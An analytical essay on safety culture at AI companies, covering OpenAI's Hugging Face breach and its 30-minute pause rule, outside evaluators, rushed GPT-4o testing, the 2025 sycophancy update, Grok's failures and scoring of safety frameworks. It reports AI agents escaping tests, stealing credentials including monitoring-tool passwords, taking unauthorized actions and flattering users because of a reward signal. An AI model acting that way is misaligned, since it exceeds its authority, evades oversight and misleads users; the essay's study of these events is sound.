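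Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety concerns. The pause wasn't purely a response to the breach. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and that Astra had played no part in the attack. But a different model from the same family had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

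Altman said in an interview that getting AI safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* cautions that the pause was only partial, since much other work continued. The delay was also temporary, and by mid-November OpenAI had released a version called GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, the company gave up weeks of progress on its most valuable work, and wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays".

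A written rule seems to have mattered here. OpenAI had published the Critical threshold before it had any model that might cross it, so executives who ignored it for Astra would have broken a public promise. Such a rule constrains a founder as well as the staff. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company plans to rewrite the framework. The new version could be stricter or looser.

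### Thirty minutes to stop

Under OpenAI's most specific reform, an automated monitor pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On June 27, the on-call staff apparently wanted a good reason to stop the test, whereas the new rule would have required a good reason to continue. They had confirmed that the activity was real, so they couldn't have dismissed the alert as false. It is uncertain whether the monitor rated the alert as severe, but if it did, the rule would have made them pause.

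The events of July 19 make a clearer case for the rule. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents stole credentials that they used to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including passwords for its monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Pausing them at 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert, could have prevented the theft.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a generous test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from that incident, and the next one may look different.

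The rule will also produce false alarms. Suppose that one severe alert in 50 is real, and that staff can rule out 40 of the 49 false ones in time. They would then pause work unnecessarily nine times for every real problem they caught. That is probably worth it for a company handling dangerous models, but it will be annoying in the week before a launch. Employees will only follow the rule if managers support people who stop a test and turn out to be wrong, as Reason's just culture also requires.

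OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the confusion in June and July more directly than a better monitor does. In May and June, people already had the information, but it didn't reach those who could use it.

The company later split up its central team for assessing catastrophic risks and moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a favorable reading of the change, which is that people can file warnings with a central team and nobody acts on them. Risk experts who sit with the engineers might have heard about the message board in May. But they would also report to managers with products to ship, and may find it harder to say no.

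### Did OpenAI keep its promise about outside evaluators?

On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

OpenAI has kept this promise only in part. The evaluators do get access that outsiders rarely have. METR can examine unfinished versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and records of the model's misbehavior, and it can choose what to look for. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers.

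But these evaluators have accepted restrictions that no employee works under. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to staff. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

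OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a different commitment, made under an agreement with the White House, and didn't mention Altman's. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

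The restrictions would make it hard to investigate another case like the Hugging Face breach. The most important questions about that breach were why the team that saw the message board in May didn't alert Stuckey, and why the on-call staff let the test run on. The answers are probably in employees' memories and chat messages, which the evaluators have the most trouble reaching. OpenAI fired its main technical contact with METR in October, for reasons he disputes, and that may make other employees less willing to talk.

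### Did the founder's story slow the response?

The two employees emailed their complaints about monitoring to top executives, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, whose reporters saw the emails. The executives cited the release schedule as their reason for continuing.

OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the employees' warnings. Deadline pressure can explain why the tests lacked monitoring, and poor escalation explains why nobody compensated for that when people noticed something strange. But "poor escalation" mostly describes what happened, not why. Employees may have kept quiet because they were busy, thought someone else was handling it, didn't see the danger, or expected executives to brush them off. OpenAI's published explanation doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and only the last would show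 that people were reluctant to speak up.

Managers who believe Altman's promises of cures may set tighter deadlines, but competition would produce the same deadlines without that belief. To blame the founder's story, we would want evidence that an executive rejected a request for more monitoring on the grounds that the world needed the model soon. The known replies mention only the release date, but reporters haven't published all the emails, and state investigators may obtain more.

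The breach also seems inconsistent with the idea that employees took Altman's story too seriously, because a company that acted on his warnings and forecasts would have isolated its hacking tests very carefully. WIRED found it perplexing that OpenAI had underestimated its own models after warning the world about rapid progress for years. Several people at the company told The Information that the breach had shocked and unsettled them. Altman's forecasts seem to have had little effect, good or bad, on routine security work.

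This case clearly shows one sign of a slower vulnerability response, since managers dismissed a warning and the weakness stayed open for months. But the warning didn't contradict the founder's story, and the managers gave an ordinary business reason for dismissing it.

### An earlier intrusion and a memo

OpenAI handled a smaller breach in early 2023 much more quietly. Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stolen details about the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

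Executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they didn't inform the FBI.

These are common reasons for keeping a breach secret, even at companies without a grand mission. They fit less well with OpenAI's own account of its work. If the company is building one of the most powerful technologies in history, stolen design details could matter more to the public than stolen customer records. As in 2026, executives applied the standards of an ordinary software company.

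Some employees drew the opposite conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his security memo that the company did too little to stop China and other foreign governments from stealing its secrets. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he first shared the memo with colleagues and some of the leadership, then sent it to board members after a serious security incident a few weeks later. He said HR then gave him a formal warning for sending it to the board and called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

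Aschenbrenner also said the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI denies this, and added that it had dealt with the 2023 breach and told the board about it before he joined. That addresses the suggestion that the board didn't know about the breach, but not his claim about why he was fired rather than warned again.

If his account is right, the company punished him for going over his managers' heads, as many companies would. He went over their heads because he believed AGI was near, and his belief in the technology's importance made him less willing to let a weakness go. He later published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the laboratories should guard it like a military secret.

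### Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies reported similar incidents. Anthropic said its Claude models had broken into real-world systems during tests. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach adds new safeguards* (2026), Anthropic found three incidents and no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Meta reported that its models had hacked real systems before release, and WIRED lists an episode at Moonshot, a Chinese company.

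Comparable failures at Anthropic and Meta weaken any explanation that depends on Altman, since Anthropic's founders talk about catastrophe more than he does and Mark Zuckerberg talks about it much less. More capable models and weak monitoring of tests are simpler explanations. However, a company's leaders still decide how much to spend on monitoring, and all of these companies may have copied each other's priorities.

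It is hard to say which company responded best. Anthropic disclosed its incidents after OpenAI had already taken most of the criticism, which made admitting them less damaging, but it could have stayed silent. Nobody has published a timeline of Anthropic's or Meta's incidents as detailed as the one for OpenAI's, so outsiders can't compare how long each company failed to act on warning signs.

OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's reassurance is less convincing because the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorized actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests, such as trying to create fake online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as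 Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported. The counts alone don't prove that Anthropic's model behaved worse, because they depend on how long and how hard the institute tested each model.

### When outsiders find the flaw

People outside AI companies find many of the weaknesses in the companies' models. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT would eventually print pieces of its training data, including a real person's contact details, if asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published their findings 90 days later, the usual waiting period in software security. Journalists at 404 Media then found that ChatGPT answered such requests with a warning that the request might break its rules. This blocks the easiest version of the attack, but the model may still have the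 data memorized.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could produce near-copies of film scenes. When he opened another account and reported more examples, the company banned him again.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, argues that AI companies are years behind the software industry in handling reports of flaws. Software companies commonly tell outsiders where to report a flaw, many promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith, and some pay rewards. AI companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards can lose an account or risk a lawsuit. AI companies that pay for reports often limit the rewards to traditional security bugs and exclude problems such as bias or dangerous advice.

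Longpre and co-authors recommend a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared center that passes each report to every company affected. The center would help because the same trick often works on several companies' models. Today a researcher might tell only one company, post the trick on social media where anyone can use it, or say nothing for fear of legal trouble.

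Companies have good reasons to be careful. A promise not to sue could protect attackers who claim, after failing, that they were doing research, and a broad program would bring in many trivial or mistaken reports. Longpre and co-authors try to prevent such abuse by making protection depend on rules of conduct, such as not looking at other people's data. Sorting through weak reports takes staff time, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford the staff.

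Outsiders also help test the theory about founders, because they don't work for the founder and needn't share the mission. If companies treat their reports as badly as warnings from employees, devotion to a leader can't be the main reason that warnings fail. The evidence from OpenAI points that way. In its summary of the *New York Times* article about the two employees, The Straits Times added that independent researchers had found several security flaws at OpenAI, and that the company had at first dismissed them too.

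## Do founder-led AI companies release products with less caution?

OpenAI and xAI have both released products after too little testing. Former xAI employees blame Elon Musk, saying he treats safety rules as a form of censorship. At OpenAI, the known causes are launch dates, misleading measurements and a habit of fixing faults after release. Sam Altman defends that habit. Comparing companies can't show whether founders make them less cautious, because founders run nearly all the leading ones.

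### Testing GPT-4o in a week

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, which calls for tests of catastrophic risks such as help with making biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter told *The Washington Post*, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush these tests, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers squeezed the tests into a single week despite employees' complaints.

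A member of the team that ran the tests gave the *Post* a milder account. He said a week was enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". His team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

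The fallback plan was a real precaution, because it would have let the company keep its launch date without releasing a dangerous model. But the schedule left little time to think about the results. The team warned the advisory group, which reviews the risk scores, that it would have to work quickly.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13 and published its safety report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on August 8. According to the report, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March until late June, so some of them were still looking for faults after the public had it. The timing was less careless than it sounds, because OpenAI had held back some of the audio and image features for further safety work.

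GPT-4o passed its rushed tests, as employees had expected. The result was probably correct, but one good outcome is weak evidence that rushed testing is reliable. If one new model in 50 were dangerous and rushed testing missed the danger one time in five, only one release in 250 would go wrong because of the rush. A company could rush for years without seeing the harm.

William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned three months before the launch, had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Neither he nor the *Post*'s sources describe anyone citing the mission to justify the rush. Google's annual developer conference opened the day after the launch, which is a simpler explanation for the timing. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

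### The update that flattered its users

The 2024 tests looked for catastrophic abilities, but GPT-4o became notorious for a fault in its personality. An update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

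When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, the score for each answer combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal rewarded flattery.

A simplified version of the score is *R* = *P* + *kT*, where *P* is the older quality score, *T* is how much users like the answer and *k* is the weight given to their opinion. Suppose an honest answer has *P* = 8 and *T* = 5, while a flattering one has *P* = 6 and *T* = 9. The honest answer scores higher when *k* is 0.25 (9.25 to 8.25), but the flattering one scores higher when *k* is 0.75 (12.75 to 11.75). OpenAI had made several other changes at the same time, each of which looked beneficial alone, and believes that together they weakened the main signal that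 had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the update, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge its behavior, said that this one "felt" slightly off. Managers launched it anyway because of the favorable results, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

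Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the overruled testers as one of several signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely. It also quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. But the episode doesn't fit the theory that a founder's story silences people. OpenAI asked the testers for their opinion, they gave it, and their managers didn't treat them as disloyal. The managers gave more weight to a measurement of what users enjoyed than to an expert's judgment of what was good for them.

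By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user data looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

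Restoring an old version can't undo harm already done. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o to market. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so the lawsuit concerns the model's earlier behavior.

### The case for releasing in steps

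In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI bases its case for iterative deployment on the expectation that AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which would let developers make each system safer by learning from the one before. OpenAI used to expect AI systems to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can prepare only by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they are, and OpenAI gives its refusal to release the full GPT-2 as an example.

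The strongest reason to release early is that laboratory tests mostly find the faults that someone thought to look for. Hardly anyone at OpenAI was testing for flattery, and only ordinary use showed how bad it was. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a better example, because the use was confined to the company. Employees tried a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored access for a limited number of people.

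The public also needs time. Altman argues that "society and technology co-evolve", and that people must get used to each level of ability before the next one arrives. A school can't write sensible rules for a system it has never seen. People who maintain important software can use one model to fix weaknesses before a stronger model makes them easy to exploit. A company that developed AI in secret for five years and then released everything at once would deprive the public of that preparation, and would have the technology to itself in the meantime.

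A rough calculation shows why small steps could be safer. Suppose AI ability will increase by ten steps, and the damage from unexpected faults in each release grows with the square of the number of steps it adds. Ten one-step releases would cause 10 × 1², or 10 units of damage, while a single ten-step release would cause 10², or 100 units.

Altman calls releasing in steps one of several safety strategies, and OpenAI has never said that it is enough. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI promised more caution as its systems approached AGI and said it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted.

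### Robinson's objection

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, thinks trial and error has become too dangerous. In his three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

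Robinson argues that iterative deployment "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects the longest quotations from the essay. The first half of the claim is arithmetic. If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, a company with 12 launches has a 46% chance of at least one.

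The second half matters more because it can reverse the calculation that favors small steps. Suppose damage grows with the square of the new system's power, not with the square of its jump over the last one. Ten releases at power levels 1 through 10, each with an unexpected fault, would then cause 1² + 2² + … + 10², or 385 units of damage, while a single release at level 10 would cause 100. Real damage probably depends on both power and surprise. The harm from chatbot flattery came mostly from surprise, and OpenAI could reverse it in days. A model that helped someone make a new pathogen would do harm because of its power, and releasing a later version would not remove the pathogen.

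He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He wrote that at OpenAI he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely". The comparison doesn't entirely support his case, because those industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. But they add that some AI disasters could be global or irreversible, leaving nobody able to learn from them.

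Others object to OpenAI's premises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, replied to the company in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI accuses OpenAI of being unclear about how fast it expects AGI to develop, and of relying on "unproven assumptions" that it ought to prove. The most important is surely that the next system will resemble the current one closely enough for lessons from the current one to apply. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2 and later advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, objected to the company's account of its history. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and learned from each, so its caution in 2019 was itself iterative deployment.

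Brundage's point matters because a company can release in steps without hurrying. It can choose how large each step is, how long to test before taking it, and how many people to include. OpenAI could have kept releasing in steps and still given GPT-4o's testers a month.

A more careful release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. On July 20, 2026, the same day its security staff connected the agents to the breach, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, which concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

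In response to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI had just shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. A month earlier, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had called "racing forward at all costs" absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026). The shelved launch and Pachocki's remark are evidence that OpenAI does not always put the launch first, but Robinson, who had seen 12 launches from the inside, still thought the company was not careful enough.

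Robinson hired a public relations firm, but says the decision to speak was his alone. He blames speed, a lack of the right experts and weak incentives from outside the company, and he describes his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. He considered staying to push for larger changes, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to discuss them. Overwork also helped explain injuries at companies with overconfident chief executives. It can leave people with no time to raise objections, even if they are neither afraid nor devoted.

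### Grok

Musk's influence on releases at xAI is easier to see. In May 2025, the company's chatbot, Grok, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's standing instructions. It promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor Grok around the clock.

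The next failure came eight weeks later, on July 8, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. In June, Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. xAI then instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI apologized on July 12. It said an update had made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. One of the instructions it blamed had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Musk attributed the failure to Grok being too eager to please.

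On July 9, the day after the posts, xAI launched a new model, Grok 4. It published no safety report, although its main American competitors usually released one with a major model. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless. Both work for competitors, but they were right that the report was missing. xAI published a short one on August 20, about six weeks after the launch. Users also found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects.

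In the last days of 2025, X made it easy to edit any posted photograph with Grok, and users began asking it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying customers, and a few days later said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

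Regulators moved faster than they had over the antisemitic posts. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, 2026, followed by California's attorney general two days later and the European Commission before the end of the month. American law has been a less reliable restraint. In October 2026, a US appeals court blocked a Minnesota law against "nudified" photographs in a lawsuit involving xAI.

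Accounts from inside the company connect the images to Musk. CNN reported in January that he had been unhappy about "over-censoring" and that three senior people who worked on safety and model behavior had recently left. *The Washington Post* reported that the safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In February, a former employee told *The Verge* that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Another said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship.

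Most of these sources are anonymous, and people who leave a company often have grievances, but their account fits Musk's public statements and xAI's instructions to Grok. Musk responded to such criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job at his companies and shouldn't belong to a powerless department that exists to reassure outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments, but someone still has to check a feature before launch, and an afternoon of trying to misuse the image editor would probably have revealed the problem.

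### A founder who warns and hurries

A founder who warns that AI could be catastrophic won't necessarily be cautious about releasing it. Musk has put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10% to 20%. While presenting Grok 4, he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Musk's idea of what makes AI dangerous may explain the combination. He has argued since 2023 that the safest AI is one that seeks the truth as hard as it can, and that training a system to be politically correct teaches it to lie. On this view, removing a restriction on what Grok may say is a safety measure. An employee who proposed a filter would seem to be making Grok more dangerous, and would have trouble citing Musk's fear of AI to support it. A founder's story can therefore weaken caution without playing down the danger of AI, if it places that danger outside the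 company's own product.

Truth-seeking explains Grok's opinions better than its images, since seeking the truth doesn't require a chatbot to generate pictures that undress strangers. xAI was also years behind its competitors and wanted attention, which both offensive answers and sexual images attract.

xAI's written rules have become weaker in one respect since then. Its August 2025 safety framework set two numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and it had to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The second condition was hardly demanding. The framework still had two numerical conditions in December 2025, but according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group quoted in *AI 177 Part 1 Tip of the Iceberg*, the latest version has neither. In February 2026 SpaceX, another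 company that Musk runs, acquired xAI, so he remained in charge.

### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use at other companies.

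The governance criteria are the most relevant to a dominant founder, because they cover who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and the company's risk culture. The median governance score was 20%, although a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 75%. At least half the companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit, which checks whether a company follows its own rules. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about drastic steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. A chief executive could therefore often release a model of doubtful safety without breaking a written promise.

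These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they have written, that the scores reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and that scoring takes judgment. A company can promise in writing that its leaders will set a good example and its employees will feel free to object, but only the employees know whether this is true. OpenAI's framework required a risk score of "medium" or lower for release. GPT-4o met that condition, but the framework didn't prevent the company from cramming the tests into a week. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the *Post* that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies faithfully.

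California's SB 53 may even encourage companies to promise less, because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A company can be caught breaking a promise of "fewer than one in 20," but probably not a promise of "an acceptable level." This could be why xAI removed its numbers. Whatever the reason, its score on paper could fall without any change in how it tests models.

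The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts reviews public evidence and companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored higher than a D for its plans to control superintelligence, though overall grades were somewhat better.

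| Company | Overall grade | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Cofounder Dario Amodei |
| OpenAI | C+ | Cofounder Sam Altman |
| Google DeepMind | C | Cofounder Demis Hassabis, within a company run by a hired chief executive |
| xAI | D | Founder Elon Musk |
| Z.ai | D | Cofounder Zhang Peng |
| Meta | D | Cofounder Mark Zuckerberg |
| DeepSeek | D | Founder Liang Wenfeng |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Eddie Wu, a cofounder of Alibaba |

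### Too few companies to compare

Every organization in the table has a founder in charge, so that can't explain why Anthropic got a C+ and xAI a D. The twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored include a few with hired chief executives, such as Microsoft, but cofounders run both the highest scorer, Anthropic, and the lowest, Cohere.

Researchers could instead test whether companies with more charismatic founders are less cautious. With only twelve companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant, which means charisma would have to account for about a third of the variation in caution. The link between narcissistic leaders and quiet teams in the Chinese factory study, at −0.45, was strong by the standards of this research but would not be significant in a sample this small.

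Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. The companies differ in age, country, wealth, customers and how far behind the leaders they are, and each of these could affect how long they test a product. Limiting the comparison to young American companies with consumer chatbots would leave about three. If rivals copy a bold founder, the comparison will also miss that founder's influence.

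Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. Altman ran OpenAI when it tested GPT-4o in a week, when it overruled its testers in 2025 and when it shelved a launch in October 2026, so something other than his presence must account for the difference. By 2026 OpenAI's models were more dangerous, a public disaster had damaged its reputation, and state investigators were questioning it.

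## Can a founder's warnings of catastrophe make a company more careful?

Dario Amodei's warnings have probably made Anthropic more careful. The company has withheld a powerful model from the general public, delayed a training run and let outside evaluators work in its offices. But the warnings also give its staff a reason to hurry, because they imply that somebody less careful must not build powerful AI first. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, largely, it said, because there were things it could not achieve without governments and other companies.

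### Why people who fear AI build it

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the founders didn't trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they took safety too lightly. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman. In a 2022 internal memo, Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20% to 30%, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

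A founder's warnings of catastrophe attract people who are already worried about it. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his team at a grantmaking foundation investigated the hypothesis "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. A company that hires such people should notice more dangers than one that hires only people who like the product.

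Their argument for building a technology they fear has three steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. The outcome depends on who builds it, so careful people should be at the front.
3. A company that falls behind loses its influence, so Anthropic has to keep pace.

Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet". Kouteiheika, a hostile online commenter, quotes the passage and replies that the real danger is a few rich and powerful people keeping the technology to themselves.

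### Where the argument can fail

The founders helped make powerful AI look inevitable. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In Karen Hao's account, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, while some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. Hao also argues that neither Google nor Chinese companies spent heavily on such models until ChatGPT succeeded. If she is right, the founders helped start the race they now give as their reason for taking part. That reason is stronger today, because several American and Chinese companies would continue the race without Anthropic.

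Having careful people in the lead helps only if care is enough to make AI safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that Anthropic looks great if AI safety mainly needs well-run operations and people who care, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. On that view, even a careful company in the lead would probably build powerful AI too soon.

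It is also unclear how close to the frontier the company has to be. Anthropic's answer changed over time, according to Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there and quit in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that the company was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* had described the same drift by 2024, when Anthropic had what many people considered the strongest public model, despite often saying at its founding that it didn't want to feed an arms race.

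A simple calculation shows how the same fear can justify either waiting or hurrying. Suppose that Anthropic and a rival each have a 50% chance of building powerful AI first, and that Anthropic's version would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Delaying for safety work would cut that risk to 8% but lower Anthropic's chance of being first to 40%.

| Risk if the rival is first | Total risk without the delay | Total risk with the delay | Better choice |
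|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11% | 10.4% | Wait |
| 18% | 14% | 14% | Either |
| 20% | 15% | 15.2% | Hurry |

Anthropic and its technology are the same in every row. The answer depends entirely on how dangerous its staff think the rival is, and they can't measure that danger. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because its own speed is harder to justify if it thinks well of them.

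In a recent example Zarkesh gives, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which companies usually guard closely, as a possible basis for a shared speed limit. He calls this "a true olive branch", though he concedes that a limit based on those figures might suit OpenAI commercially. *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also complained that Amodei had given the disclosure a single dismissive sentence.

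Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than others would. But he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026) that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to "change the circumstances". By this standard, Anthropic's founders should be doing everything they can to end the race, not just running a careful laboratory.

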